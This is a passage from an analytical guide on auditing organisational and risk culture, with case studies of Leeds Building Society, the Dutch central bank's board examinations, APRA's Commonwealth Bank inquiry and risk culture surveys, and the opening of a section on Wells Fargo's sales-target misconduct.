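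For an organization the size of Leeds, a broad survey followed by close study of the areas that look worst would probably find more local problems per hour of work than 200 interviews spread evenly. The Leeds design works better when the board wants to know how its view differs from everyone else's. It also doesn't depend on a survey to show auditors where to look.

The guide is also stricter about evidence. Under it, auditors analyze each source separately before comparing them. In its example, 20 interviewees say unprompted that people avoid admitting mistakes, and 80% of survey respondents agree. Records also show that errors take a long time to reach the log, that several incidents arose from unreported errors, and that few people use the reporting tool.

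### What the auditors reported, and whether they were right

The Leeds auditors took their results to the board in 2015, covering positive views and themes for improvement. The chief executive started a program of changes in response. The society also put the results and planned actions on its intranet for all staff, where participants could check whether the report matched what they had said. For 2016, the auditors planned to add cultural indicators to their other audits and report them to the audit committee and board in a scorecard.

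The FRC describes how the society audited its culture but not what the culture was like. It gives none of the scores and leaves out the interview questions, the weakest theme, the size of the gap between board and staff, and the content of the chief executive's program. The society told its members even less. Its 2015 annual report includes the single word "Culture" in a list of the subjects internal audit covered.

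The FRC also does not describe any test of whether the conclusions were correct. The accounting firm KPMG reviewed the audit function in 2015 and found that it complied with professional standards, but that finding concerns how the auditors worked. Leeds Building Society's *Annual Report & Accounts 2016* (2017) puts staff engagement at 78%, up from 76% the year before. This is mildly encouraging, but engagement is different from the six themes, and it was one of the measures for executives' bonuses in 2016. Arzadon and colleagues describe an organization that would pay its technology staff no bonus unless the most severe category of outage fell to almost zero. The staff hit the target by refusing to put any outage in that category, even after an hour without a connection. There is no sign of anything similar at Leeds, but the engagement figure is a poor check on the audit because it affected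 executives' pay.

Leeds Building Society says that in 2018 it found a weakness in how it followed up audits in general. In a small number of areas, managers' controls had lapsed after being introduced in response to higher-priority audit recommendations. The auditors began testing all such actions again after twelve months. For culture audits, the Australian guide recommends a follow-up after 12 to 18 months.

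A follow-up shows whether things improved, but testing the original conclusions requires evidence from outside the interviews. The auditors could have predicted which departments would have the most overdue actions, upheld complaints and late error reports over the next two years, and then checked. They could not have done this for individual branches, because 200 interviewees across 67 branches would average only about three per branch, even if none worked at head office.

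The auditors could also have worked backward from a known problem, as with the construction company's safety incidents. In its 2015 accounts, the society set aside more money for possible compensation over a buildings and contents insurance product. The auditors could have compared what the people who worked on that product had noticed and reported with what staff in general had said about speaking up.

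## The Dutch central bank's examinations of boardroom behavior

De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, supervises the financial soundness of the country's banks, insurers and pension funds. Since about 2010 it has also examined how their boards behave, sometimes by sitting in on meetings. Unlike the auditors at Leeds, its examiners do not work for the people they assess, and the board has to cooperate. Much of what outsiders know about the method comes from DNB's 2015 book *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*. The book is not a neutral source, because DNB wrote it to interest other supervisors in this kind of work.

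### Why a central bank hired psychologists

Before the 2008 financial crisis, DNB mainly checked financial figures, risk controls and the fitness of individual directors. The crisis led it to conclude that more rules would not be enough unless it also examined behavior, which might reveal risks before they caused losses.

DNB later illustrated the point with Libor, an interest rate that traders at several banks manipulated. Rabobank, a Dutch bank that had to pay €774 million, blamed a few individuals and disciplined them. DNB thought this left open whether leadership, strategy or incentives had encouraged the traders. If so, their replacements would face the same pressures.

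The usual economic model assumes that people weigh all the information and choose the best option. It does not explain why a board that knows about a risk never discusses it. Psychologists had studied such group failures for decades, so the Dutch central bank (DNB) hired behavioral specialists, including organizational psychologists, to work alongside its other supervisors.

The idea met with skepticism both inside and outside DNB. According to Frank Elderson, an executive director at DNB when the book came out, critics asked whether DNB was exceeding its remit and doing the work of consultants. DNB replied that its task was to protect financial stability, so it had to watch anything that might threaten that stability, an argument that could justify examining almost anything a bank does.

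### Behavior, group dynamics and mindset

DNB pictures culture as an iceberg with three levels, adapted from Schein. The visible part is behavior, which is anything people do that others can see or hear. Examiners try to keep it separate from their own interpretation. For example, "she is running down the street" describes behavior, while "she is late for the subway" is an interpretation. They concentrate on how people make decisions, lead and communicate. Below the surface are group dynamics, which include how members relate to one another, who has influence and whether they trust each other. The deepest level is mindset, the beliefs that people take for granted.

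The lower layers matter because the same behavior can have different causes. DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023), a review of later examinations, describes two banks where senior managers decided slowly, failed to deal with integrity problems and split into hostile groups. At one bank, they disagreed about the bank's purpose, and therefore about how much weight its control functions deserved; at the other, about whether loyal veterans or newcomers should lead it. A new rule on decision deadlines probably would not have helped either bank.

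DNB examines groups, because it tests the fitness of individual directors separately. It looks for recurring patterns, and it sets minimum standards rather than prescribing an ideal culture. For example, it regards groupthink, in which the wish to agree stops people from examining a decision critically, as a risk on any board.

### How an examination proceeds

DNB sometimes turns to its behavior specialists when ordinary supervision has stopped working. At one midsize institution with a history of compliance problems, a fine and a stronger position for risk management had made little difference, and the regular supervisors wanted to know why.

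The team first studies the institution's market, business model, organization charts, codes of conduct and staff surveys, and asks the regular supervisors what they have noticed. It then chooses a focus. At one large institution, for example, supervisors could not tell whether the management board, which runs the company, or the supervisory board, which oversees it, was really in charge, so the team focused on that question. The team also picks one strategic decision to trace, such as a merger or an investment, because it gives everyone the same event to discuss and has left a written record.

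Before going further, the examiners meet the management board in person to explain what they plan to do. They acknowledge that they are asking the board to be open in a relationship it did not choose.

Next the examiners read the documents behind the chosen decision, such as minutes and scenario plans, and use them to prepare interview questions. Each director also completes a self-assessment covering the board's decision-making, leadership, communication and group dynamics, and the director's own social skills and capacity for reflection. Some directors have instead sent a résumé or a letter saying they did not understand the questions, but DNB generally insists on the self-assessment. A staff survey can extend the inquiry to the rest of the organization.

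The examiners rely mainly on interviews. They ask what part each person was supposed to play in the decision, what they actually did, and why. They also note emotions and recurring words. On one board the word was "respect", so they asked every director what it meant. They concluded that the directors were still being polite because they did not know each other well, and that this politeness hindered plain criticism.

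Two examiners may then observe a board meeting. They focus less on the agenda than on who speaks, for how long, whom the chair calls on, whose remarks change the discussion, and how the others listen. At one meeting, the chief executive and the finance chief whispered while the chair was speaking. The chief executive sat an arm's length from the table with folded arms, and another director stared at the ceiling. The examiners suspected distrust, and afterward all the directors admitted it.

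Each examiner first sorts the findings alone. The team then compares them and accepts a pattern only if several methods support it. Uninvolved supervisors question the team's reasoning, as do colleagues from the Netherlands Authority for the Financial Markets, the other Dutch financial supervisor. The team settles on a conclusion and has it challenged once more.

DNB expresses its conclusion as a color. Green means DNB sees no need to intervene for now. Orange means there are serious risks that have usually not yet caused major financial problems, so DNB explains what it expects and tries to persuade the board to change. Red means quick action is needed, with formal measures if necessary. DNB prefers to give its feedback in a confrontational conversation because it believes directors are more likely to change if they recognize the problem themselves. The board chooses its own remedies, and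 DNB monitors whether they work.

DNB says a board belongs in the red category when it cannot question its own beliefs and does not recognize its risky behavior. A board that rejects DNB's findings for good reasons could look much like one in denial, so it may be safer for directors to agree.

### What counts as good behavior

DNB chose criteria for decision-making that already appear in regulation, visibly affect decisions and can respond to intervention. The table lists the book's main criteria, with warning signs from the book and from DNB's *Leading by example*, a 2013 report on its early examinations.

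| Area | What DNB expects | Warning signs |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Roles are clear; risk and compliance staff contribute early; papers set out alternatives and their drawbacks; directors challenge one another | Directors give up minority views; they discuss only what everyone already knows; disagreements become personal |
| Leadership | Leaders have a clear purpose, reflect on their effect on others, adapt their style, make room for discussion, set demanding but realistic targets and set an example | The chair opens with their own view; staff do not dare ask for help; someone without formal responsibility has the real power |
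| Communication | Directors speak openly with each other and explain the strategy to staff | Directors are too brusque or too polite; staff do not know the strategy and act on their own |

DNB also asks whether a decision is balanced, meaning that the board has weighed the risks and the interests of everyone affected, and whether it is consistent with the institution's long-term objectives. The examiners take the situation into account. A board may need a directive chair in a crisis, so they consider whether the chair can also lead in other ways. They still have to judge for themselves how much dissent is enough.

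### A board that bought shares it had banned

The book's clearest example is a small institution within a larger group. The institution had been making serious losses, and its investment strategy banned a class of shares on which it had lost heavily before. The board still approved a proposal that included those shares, probably hoping to raise income.

When DNB traced the decision, it found that the board had not involved risk management and compliance early enough. The risk analysis left out several major risks, and the directors considered the consequences only superficially. The chief executive pushed the proposal through and obstructed further questions. Nobody had analyzed the previous year's disastrous results. The whole organization seemed to believe that this year would be better, probably in part because it expected its parent company to help if things went wrong.

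DNB concluded that the directors had looked for solutions before establishing the facts and the possible risks, and attributed this to both a badly organized process and the directors' behavior. The organization did not learn from its mistakes and kept making ill-prepared decisions that nobody had properly challenged. The investment cost the institution a substantial part of its capital. The book's general findings on boards include the risk that directors who do not keep to their strategy will make risky decisions that lose money.

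An ordinary auditor who compared the purchase with the investment policy would have found the breach. DNB also explained why it happened, and its explanation suggests that giving the risk department an early veto might help. A stricter ban would do little to restrain a board that had ignored the existing one.

The example is weaker because DNB already knew about the loss when it described the case. If the shares had risen, the same chief executive might have seemed decisive. Another case in the book comes closer to identifying a risk in advance. Traders at a large institution based their decisions mostly on the effect on profit and on whether a trade was within its limits. They did not review their decisions afterward, so they never developed shared norms for difficult cases. DNB does not report whether the department later lost money.

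### What DNB found, at first and later

According to the book, DNB had carried out 52 examinations by early 2015, although the sector figures it gives add up to 54: 20 at banks, 17 at insurers, 11 at pension funds and 6 at trust offices, which administer companies for their owners. More than half of the boards examined had serious problems with their culture. DNB mostly examines institutions that are large or that already worry it, so these boards are not representative of boards in general.

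*Leading by example* covers about 30 examinations from 2011 and 2012. Many chairs preferred a dominant style. Some let everyone speak and then announced their own conclusion, ignoring what the others had said. Few organizations had taken steps to make sure that directors challenged one another, and when directors did so, it was often because the board happened to have the right mix of people. A good track record could make a board self-satisfied. Some pension fund boards had split into employer and employee camps. Some boards had lost money because they gave too little thought to a decision's risks.

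DNB reported that most of the institutions with high-risk behavior took decisive action afterward. Some changed their board's membership, while others revised their strategy or hired coaches.

The 2023 review covers 19 banks examined since 2015, nine of them from outside the Netherlands. Most had worked on their decision-making, for example by circulating better information earlier and recording the views of control functions. At about half, employees saw senior managers as role models. But the board's decision-making was still a problem at half of the banks, and half overestimated their own risk culture. Senior managers at one bank thought they were "invincible" at managing risk. Almost a third of the banks had trouble handling conflict at the top.

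One of the review's examples shows how leaders can undermine a policy without changing any bonus. At a bank that officially gave risk management high priority, senior managers gave close attention to commercial successes but none to business that staff had turned down as too risky. Employees concluded that commercial success mattered more.

DNB believes that banks now pay more systematic attention to behavior than they did before 2015. The percentages cannot confirm this, because the two periods cover different institutions and, as DNB acknowledges, it tailors each examination to the institution. Repeated examinations of the same bank are better evidence. At two such banks, DNB first found little self-reflection and some teams where people did not feel safe to make mistakes. Both banks later worked on these problems, but one still rushed to act without understanding the causes, and the other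 still left little room to discuss how people worked together. DNB had recommended many of the changes, so it was also judging the effect of its own advice.

The review acknowledges that supervisors' detailed questions and required measures may also push banks toward quick fixes. A bank that feels under pressure from DNB may produce an action plan before it has found out what went wrong.

### How much a watched meeting can show

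Directors who know a supervisor is in the room have good reason to behave well. DNB says that observed meetings soon become fairly natural, and quotes Alex Wynaendts, then chief executive of the insurer Aegon, who said his board's meeting felt normal within minutes. This is weak evidence, since a chief executive may not notice that others have become more careful. More convincingly, DNB says it does not draw major conclusions from one meeting, and usually observes the board late in the examination to check its other evidence.

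Observing a board that knows it is being watched can still confirm a problem, but it is a poor way to rule one out. Suppose the examiners think there is a 50% chance that a chair usually dominates the board, and that a dominant chair would show it in 80% of ordinary meetings but only 40% of watched ones, while any other chair would appear dominant in 5% of either. If the examiners see dominance at a watched meeting, the probability rises to 89%, close to the 94% that an unwatched meeting would give. If they do not see it, the probability falls only to 39%, compared with 17% for an unwatched meeting.

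Observers can also see what they expect. In DNB's experience, observing a meeting strengthens the picture from the other methods. Either the earlier picture is usually right, or examiners who have already heard about a domineering chair interpret the meeting accordingly. DNB could find out which by sending two observers who had not seen the interview notes.

People may also hold back in interviews, because some examinations have led to the dismissal of directors. DNB says people are often surprised by how much they tell its examiners. That is encouraging, but anyone who held something back would be unlikely to tell DNB.

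### A broad legal standard

Dutch law requires a bank to organize itself in a way that ensures controlled and sound business operations. DNB relies partly on European guidelines to connect this law to a chair's behavior. Under those guidelines, the directors who oversee a bank must be ready to challenge those who run it. A board cannot meet that requirement if nobody dares to disagree, so DNB argues that it has to look at behavior as well as structure.

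This is a good argument for examining whether directors challenge one another. The 2023 review also encourages directors to discuss their feelings about working together, but it is less clear that the law requires this. DNB answers that it enforces only minimum standards and leaves each institution to define its own culture. However, a board that could face formal measures would reasonably want to know in advance what the minimum is.

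The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, has run into the same difficulty. Examinations of this kind have taken place at European level since 2014, and DNB says its method, which includes observing boards, has become part of the ECB's supervisory system. The ECB's annual review of each bank also covers internal governance and risk management, according to the ECB's *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024).

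The ECB wrote that draft to spell out its expectations. It was meant to replace a 2016 supervisory statement, according to Banque de France's *ECB consults on governance and risk culture* (2024). Covington's *ECB publishes draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024) notes that the ECB had concluded that banks' progress was generally insufficient. The consultation drew more than 1,000 comments. In June 2026 the ECB (2026) announced that it would replace the draft with a report containing only good practices, planned for the first quarter of 2027.

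Elderson (2026), now vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, explains the reasons in *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*. He cites the comments and a pending revision of the European guidelines on internal governance. He writes that a bank may comply fully with the law without adopting any of the good practices, and that departing from a guide should not by itself cause supervisors to react. In his view, they should discuss the underlying risk and explain how it relates to the law.

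This means banks do not have to copy a model that does not suit them. It also leaves more to the judgment of individual supervisors, so two banks with similar boards could receive different assessments. An internal auditor who wants a criterion for board behavior can borrow ideas from the ECB's report but cannot treat a departure from it as a breach.

### Whether the examinations prevent failures

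DNB keeps its findings on each institution confidential and presents its cases anonymously. It argues that sharing supervisory information would damage trust between the sector and its supervisors. Directors would probably say less if their words might appear in a newspaper. But confidentiality prevents outsiders from checking whether the boards DNB rated red did worse than those it rated green.

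An independent consultancy evaluated DNB's program by consulting board members from nine institutions, experts and other interested parties, including the finance ministry. They were mostly positive and praised the way DNB made "soft" subjects measurable. This shows that people who knew the method found it acceptable, but not that it worked. DNB offers no controlled comparison showing that the method led to fewer failures.

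DNB also cites a literature review that identified 55 papers on culture and performance published since 2000, most of which found a link. Success can also improve a company's culture, though, so a link does not show that changing the culture would prevent a failure. In another study DNB cites, employees in high-integrity cultures were 67% less likely to observe misconduct than those in low-integrity cultures. If the same employees described both the culture and the misconduct, those unhappy at work may have given worse answers to both questions.

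Elderson goes further and says that bad governance is often the earliest and most reliable warning sign that a bank is in trouble. He cites one of his own speeches as the source. The claim is plausible, but testing it would require counting the badly governed banks that never got into trouble as well as those that did.

It is hard to tell whether the examinations prevent bank failures, partly because failures are rare. If 1% of banks failed each year, a group of 20 would have about two failures in ten years. An examination program that halved the risk would reduce this to one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DNB also examines institutions that already worry it, so they might do worse than others even if the examinations helped.

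More frequent events, such as repeated compliance breaches or major decisions that reach the risk department too late, would make a better test. When DNB is equally worried about several institutions but can examine only some of them that year, it could choose which ones at random and compare them with the others before examining the rest. It could publish the combined results without naming anyone, but because the Netherlands has few large banks, it would have to leave out details that might identify them.

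## The Commonwealth Bank inquiry and Australia's risk culture surveys

DNB keeps its judgments of individual boards confidential. But in 2018 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds, published a similar judgment of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest financial institution. *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* (Laker, Broadbent and Samuel, 2018) quotes from internal audits, committee minutes and executives' emails, so readers can see how the inquiry got from the bank's records to conclusions about its culture.

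### Why APRA opened an inquiry

The bank was very profitable and ranked first among Australia's large banks for customer satisfaction, but it had also been through a decade of scandals. It had mis-sold loans that customers used to invest, charged for financial advice it did not give, and used an outdated definition of a heart attack in its life insurance. In August 2017 AUSTRAC, the agency that enforces Australia's anti-money-laundering law, sued the bank for repeated breaches. APRA announced the inquiry later that month.

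John Laker had chaired APRA for 11 years, until 2014. Graeme Samuel had run the competition regulator, and Jillian Broadbent was a company director who had sat on the central bank's board. APRA staff and consultants from Oliver Wyman did much of the fieldwork and first drafting. Elizabeth Arzadon, a member of the team, later co-wrote the Australian guide to auditing risk culture.

None of the three panel members worked for the bank, but the panel was less independent of APRA. It concentrated on the previous five years, and Laker was still in charge of APRA when that period began. Its terms of reference did not cover whether APRA should have acted sooner.

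### What the panel had to work with

The panel had a little over six months and used these sources:

| Source | Scale |
|---|---|
| Documents | More than 10,000, including board papers, minutes, audit reports and emails |
| General interviews | More than 90, with current and former directors and senior staff |
| Interviews about culture | 11 members of the executive committee |
| Focus groups | 11 sessions of 90 minutes, with about 110 managers chosen at random |
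| Staff survey | 61 questions; nearly 10,000 invitations and about 6,000 replies |

The inquiry also traced how the bank had handled several past incidents. The survey went only to the bank's upper layers, roughly a fifth of all employees, so it was a poor guide to what junior branch staff thought.

Records have an advantage over the board meetings that DNB observes, because people wrote most of the records before anyone expected an inquiry. But the bank supplied the documents. Raaijmakers, in *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture*, argues that supervisors can rarely discover unwritten rules from policies and controls alone. She used to lead DNB's program, so she has a professional stake in more direct methods, but the panel seems to have agreed, since it used interviews, focus groups and the survey to help explain what it found in the files.

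### Three audit reports on money laundering

The bank's internal auditors gave their most serious reports a "Red" rating. They issued the first Red report on money laundering controls in 2013. When they checked progress in December 2014, they found that four of five issues had been closed without being fully fixed. In their second Red report, in 2015, they noted that there had been no progress on one problem from 2013 because nobody was responsible for the process. In the third, in September 2016, they wrote that the bank had been "slow to address" many known problems. AUSTRAC sued the bank 11 months later.

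The board's audit committee discussed the second report in August 2015. Members other than the chair rarely asked for full reports and relied on a summary by internal audit. The managers responsible for the problems did not have to appear. The committee did not formally refer the matter to the board's risk committee, and people who sat only on the risk committee told the panel they could not remember receiving any of the Red reports. The full board asked for a further update that year, but money laundering did not become the top operational risk in the risk committee's papers until November 2016.

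Several business unit heads were worried about these controls between 2014 and 2016, and some told the risk department or acted within their own units. The executive committee, where they all met, produced no joint response until March 2016. One executive told the panel that the risk department had been accountable for compliance, but under the bank's rules each business unit was responsible for the risks it created.

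### From delay to complacency

The delay does not prove that the bank was complacent, because it may have lacked the people to do the work. Some evidence supports this explanation. In 2014–15 the bank raised its budget for group projects from about A$850 million to A$1.2 billion, then cut it the next year because it could not complete the extra projects. Laker and colleagues accept that this was a real constraint.

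A shortage of staff does not explain the other failures. The audit committee did not routinely read audit reports or ask managers about missed deadlines, although doing so takes little capacity. Directors and senior leaders nevertheless described the committee as "slick" and "world class." When the finance team reviewed proposed compliance projects, one of its questions was "Any fines levied historically?" If executives rejected or postponed a project, nobody assessed the risk of going without it.

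The panel found a similar pattern in the sale of credit card insurance. In April 2015 auditors reported that about 64,000 customers had been unemployed when the bank sold them the insurance, so they were unlikely to be able to claim for losing a job. The bank began asking customers in branches and on the phone whether they had work, but people who bought online got only a warning in the small print. Managers told the audit committee in February 2016 that the issue was closed. In August 2017 another regulator announced that the bank would refund more than A$10 million to 65,000 customers.

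The panel concluded from cases like these that financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank. The panel contrasted the bank's "chronic ease" with the "chronic unease" that hazardous industries try to cultivate. The bank tended to act on a problem only after a regulator, an auditor or the press forced it to, and it learned little from its mistakes.

Executives' reluctance to challenge one another had a well-meant origin. Senior staff remembered the bank before 2011 as combative, and the next chief executive had encouraged them to trust one another. By the time of the inquiry, some executives saw serious criticism as a failure to collaborate. They described the executive committee as an "advisory panel" to the chief executive and hesitated to comment on each other's units.

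The same chief executive ran a campaign to get staff to speak up, and it partly worked. Staff logged more problems, and many in the focus groups said they felt safe doing so. But managers were slow to fix these problems, and some employees came to expect that nothing would happen. An auditor who tested only whether staff raised concerns might have rated the bank favourably.

The bank was also slow to learn from customers. It logged 885,849 complaints in one year, reviewed about 30,000 of them (3.4%) for wider problems, and found about 250 possible ones. The board received customer satisfaction scores but no figures on complaints.

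The bank's pay system did little to correct these problems. Managers could cut bonuses for poor risk management, but in 2015–16, 457 of the 738 employees who only partly met the bank's requirements received no cut. Nobody with that rating at general manager level or above had their bonus reduced. In the staff survey, more than 90% said their objectives encouraged them to manage risk well, but only about half agreed that the bank penalized people for taking unacceptable risks that produced a sale or saved money.

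### What the auditors found and what they missed

Internal audit had discovered many of the bank's most serious problems, but the bank was slow to fix them. In October 2017 the panel looked at serious findings that were still open from audits with an unsatisfactory rating. Of these findings, 39% were over two years old, and managers had extended the deadline at least twice for more than a quarter.

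Other figures from the issue log are harder to interpret. The average time to resolve a serious issue rose from 200 to 275 days over three years. The share of audit issues that business units closed without a full fix fell from 12% to 8% during 2016, so the longer times may partly reflect better repairs rather than growing neglect. The number of logged issues rose by 24% that year, mainly because business staff reported more. Repeated extensions are a better sign of neglect, because each one means that managers missed a date they had agreed to.

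The auditors also reviewed risk culture directly and consistently reported that staff were highly aware of risk. That was probably true, but a lack of awareness was not the bank's main problem. The auditors' own list of overdue findings was better evidence of its risk culture.

Arzadon and colleagues explain that APRA requires boards to form a view of their institution's risk culture and to make sure that any necessary changes happen. In 2017 Commonwealth Bank's board received a report on risk culture that mentioned criticisms from outside reviewers. The actions proposed in the report concerned frameworks and policies, and did not address those criticisms.

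The panel recommended that the audit committee question the managers responsible for serious findings and hold them to their deadlines. In late 2017 the committee had already told internal audit to monitor fixes independently and report every quarter. Both expected this to last only until the risk department could take over. The panel welcomed the extra checks and warned against returning to the earlier practice.

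### Did the panel find what it expected to find?

The inquiry was exposed to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to think it was predictable. APRA had asked the panel to identify the cultural causes of incidents that had already damaged the bank, so the panel was unlikely to conclude that culture had played no part.

The best defense is that several reviewers had said much the same thing before the lawsuit. The auditors had issued Red reports, and in December 2015 APRA told the bank that its framework was "not effectively identifying, escalating, and addressing significant operational risks." That month APRA's chair described the bank to its board as "bureaucratic and arrogant." The bank accepted some specific failings but rejected the general conclusion.

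The panel also found the same behavior where there had been no scandal, in a case where the bad management is clear without hindsight. In 2006 the bank introduced a system for recording the collateral behind its loans, but by late 2014 the system still had no business owner. Executives argued about who should take it on until the chief executive picked two managers.

A more serious difficulty is that an inquiry that starts with scandals can't show how often neglected findings cause them. Suppose a bank has 100 serious findings that are more than two years old, and five of them lead to scandals. The inquiry would find a neglected finding behind every scandal, even though 95 of the 100 caused none. The neglect would still be a failing, but a poor predictor of scandal. Measuring how well it predicts scandal would require following all the old findings, at Commonwealth Bank and at other banks.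 Laker and colleagues often describe what better-run banks do, but give no figures for how many overdue findings those banks have.

The bank's directors judged executives' handling of risk by its results. In early August 2017 their pay committee planned to reduce executives' bonuses for control weaknesses, including weak controls against money laundering, but still to pay the chief executive a bonus of about 85% of fixed pay. After AUSTRAC sued, the board cut the bonuses of the chief executive and all the group executives to zero. The panel thought the committee had known enough before the lawsuit to justify a larger cut than it had planned.

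The evidence is strong that the bank neglected known problems, and fairly strong that complacency was one reason. The evidence that complacency caused the scandals is weaker, because equally complacent banks may have avoided scandal. Reviewers could test their judgment by reading files from several banks with the outcomes removed and predicting which banks got into trouble.

### A billion dollars of extra capital

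APRA responded to the report by adding A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success `Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018). The bank kept the money, unlike with a fine, but had to fund more of its business with shareholders' capital, which usually costs more than borrowing. If that capital cost eight percentage points more, the requirement would cost the bank about A$80 million a year.

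The bank also signed an enforceable undertaking, a formal promise to the regulator. Commonwealth Bank (2018) told investors that it had 60 days to agree with APRA on a plan that addressed every recommendation, with a timeline and a responsible executive for each action. It also had to appoint an independent reviewer, approved by APRA, to report to the regulator every three months. The consulting firm Promontory took the role.

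APRA reduced the extra capital requirement in November 2020. In October 2021 Commonwealth Bank (2021) published Promontory's thirteenth report and announced that it had completed the plan. Its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said the bank now had to show that the changes would last.

A continuing cost gives a bank a reason to keep working after press coverage fades. But it also rewards the bank for completing a list of actions, and this bank had a history of marking problems as fixed when they were not. The reviewer was a safeguard against that, although a firm appointed by the bank is not fully independent. A more direct test would be to repeat the 2017 measurements and see whether managers still repeatedly extend their deadlines.

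The penalty could also make later inquiries harder. The bank cooperated fully and handed over its records voluntarily, and APRA then published the criticism and raised the bank's capital requirement. Executives at other banks may have decided to put less in writing.

### Asking the whole industry

APRA then had other institutions assess themselves, and in 2021 it began surveying their employees directly. APRA's *Risk Culture 10 Dimensions* lists what it wanted to measure. Five of the dimensions concern behavior: leadership, decision-making and challenge, communication and escalation, risk capabilities, and alignment with purpose and values. The other five concern formal arrangements: risk appetite and strategy, risk governance and controls, responsibility and accountability, performance management and incentives, and the board's oversight of risk culture.

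In the questionnaire that APRA published, employees said how far they agreed with statements such as "I know the level of risk I can take in my role" and "My direct manager 'walks the talk' on risk management."

APRA piloted its risk culture survey at 10 general insurers in early 2021. According to ifa's *APRA to release results of pilot risk culture survey*, APRA sent about 40 questions to roughly 11,600 people, and 62% replied. APRA's *Transforming risk culture* reports that an average of 20% failed an attention check, a question meant to catch people who were not reading properly, and APRA discarded their answers.

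Between October and December 2021, APRA invited all employees of 18 banks and similar lenders, about 165,500 people, to take its risk culture survey. The response rate was 42% at the five largest banks and 59% at the others, and only 6% to 7% of respondents failed the attention check. Libatique reports in *APRA boss on improving the risk culture in financial services* that, including the pilot and a further 33 insurers and pension funds, the surveys reached 61 institutions and more than 230,000 employees.

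APRA's *No room for complacency on bank risk culture* reports that surveyed employees were mostly positive about how their banks communicated and escalated risks. But some weaknesses that the Commonwealth Bank inquiry had found remained, including unclear responsibilities. Three-quarters of executives thought their bank had committed enough resources to improving risk management, while legal, risk and compliance staff were far less positive. Executives were also eight percentage points more likely than staff without management duties to answer favorably about whether people felt safe to speak up.

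APRA warns that the results are employees' opinions and cannot establish a bank's risk culture without other evidence. It also says that for most banks the low scores matched problems its supervisors already knew about. This is encouraging, but APRA did not report whether low-scoring banks went on to harm more customers.

Low response rates add to the uncertainty. If 40% of a large bank's staff replied to a survey and 80% of them agreed with a statement, but only 60% of the other staff would have agreed, the true figure would be 68%. An attention check cannot correct for this or for safe answers.

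The results came out on November 10, 2022, according to Guerdon Associates' *APRA* (2022). The consultancy noted that APRA had not compared them directly with the results of a 2018 exercise, so it was hard to tell whether anything had improved. APRA saw value in repeating the survey periodically but had not decided when.

### What comparison with other banks can show

In the pilot, APRA calculated the share of employees at each institution who agreed or strongly agreed with the statements in each dimension, then sorted the institutions into quarters by that share. The comparison helps a board interpret its own score. If 75% of staff agree that their leaders welcome challenge, the board needs to know whether the figure elsewhere is usually 60% or 90% before it can tell whether to worry.

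Comparing institutions also shows which gaps are ordinary. Risk and compliance staff tend to answer more negatively than executives at most institutions, so that gap is a warning only where it is unusually wide. When APRA asked executives whether people understood their roles in managing risk, agreement varied by 42 percentage points between the highest and lowest banks. A bank near the bottom of that range would have good reason to investigate.

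A ranking cannot show whether the best institutions are good enough. If every bank's score fell by 20 points, the order would stay the same, and a quarter of the banks would still be in the top group. Commonwealth Bank's history shows the danger of relying on comparisons, since its leaders had taken comfort from outperforming other Australian banks on profit and customer satisfaction. In a separate review of pay at large financial institutions, APRA found that they rarely cut individual executives' pay for poor risk management, so a bank that never did so could have looked fairly normal.

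The panel dealt with this by looking abroad and at oil and gas, nuclear power and aviation. It concluded that banks around the world lagged behind the best practice in those industries. Supervisors can also set standards that do not depend on how rivals perform, such as a rule that no serious audit finding may stay open for more than two years without the board's approval.

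## Wells Fargo's sales targets and the audits that missed them

Auditors at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, rated the relevant controls as effective while branch staff were opening accounts that customers had not requested. Staff did this largely because managers set sales targets that many branches could not meet honestly. The failure differed from the one at Commonwealth Bank, where auditors reported serious problems and managers did not fix them. Most of the evidence was in Wells Fargo's own records, so the case is useful for learning to analyze incentives and use behavioral indicators.

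The main account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). Four independent directors oversaw the investigation, and the law firm Shearman & Sterling conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors were judging their own board, so they had some reason to stress what executives had kept from them. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, declined to be interviewed. However, many of the findings are based on outside consultants' analysis of figures from the bank's databases.

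### From a sales target to a false account

The retail bank, known as the Community Bank, had more than 6,000 branches. Its leaders wanted the branches to sell more products every year, and counted each checking account, savings account or credit card as a product. People at the bank called the annual targets "50/50 plans", because leaders expected only half of the regions to meet them. Leaders also set each new target above the previous year's sales, which included accounts that customers never used.

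The bank passed sales pressure down through rankings in daily and monthly "Motivator" reports, which compared results for units as small as districts. In a campaign called "Jump into January", the bank raised daily targets for the month, and bankers listed friends and relatives as prospects. Many held back December accounts to count them in January. The head of the Arizona region held several calls a day about sales, and Tolstedt presented her as a model for other regions.

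Sales bonuses were small compared with what a banker could lose by missing the target. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter, and one who made 11 could earn $500. A quarter has about 63 working days, so the extra $250 came to about $2 for each of some 126 additional sales. After 2010 the bank also tied performance ratings to sales, and many employees believed they could lose their jobs for selling too little. The directors found that this sometimes happened but did not establish how often.

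Shearman & Sterling read 1,341 records of misconduct investigations that ended in a dismissal or resignation. The employees frequently blamed sales pressure and rarely mentioned bonuses. Their explanation is plausible because the sums involved were small, although people who have been caught may prefer to blame their managers, and the lawyers did not draw a random sample. In only nine of the records did anyone accuse a district manager of explicitly directing misconduct, but the targets could produce it without such an order.

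One branch manager had opened accounts for her family to meet sales targets. Five of her relatives held 81 accounts, including 24 in the name of a teenage daughter. Other employees opened accounts without customers' consent or, in a practice known as simulated funding, moved customers' money into new accounts so that the accounts would look used. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts, opened between May 2011 and July 2015, that might have involved simulated funding. According to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, defense lawyers have criticized how the estimates were made, and nobody is likely ever to know the full extent of the wrongdoing.

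### What the auditors examined

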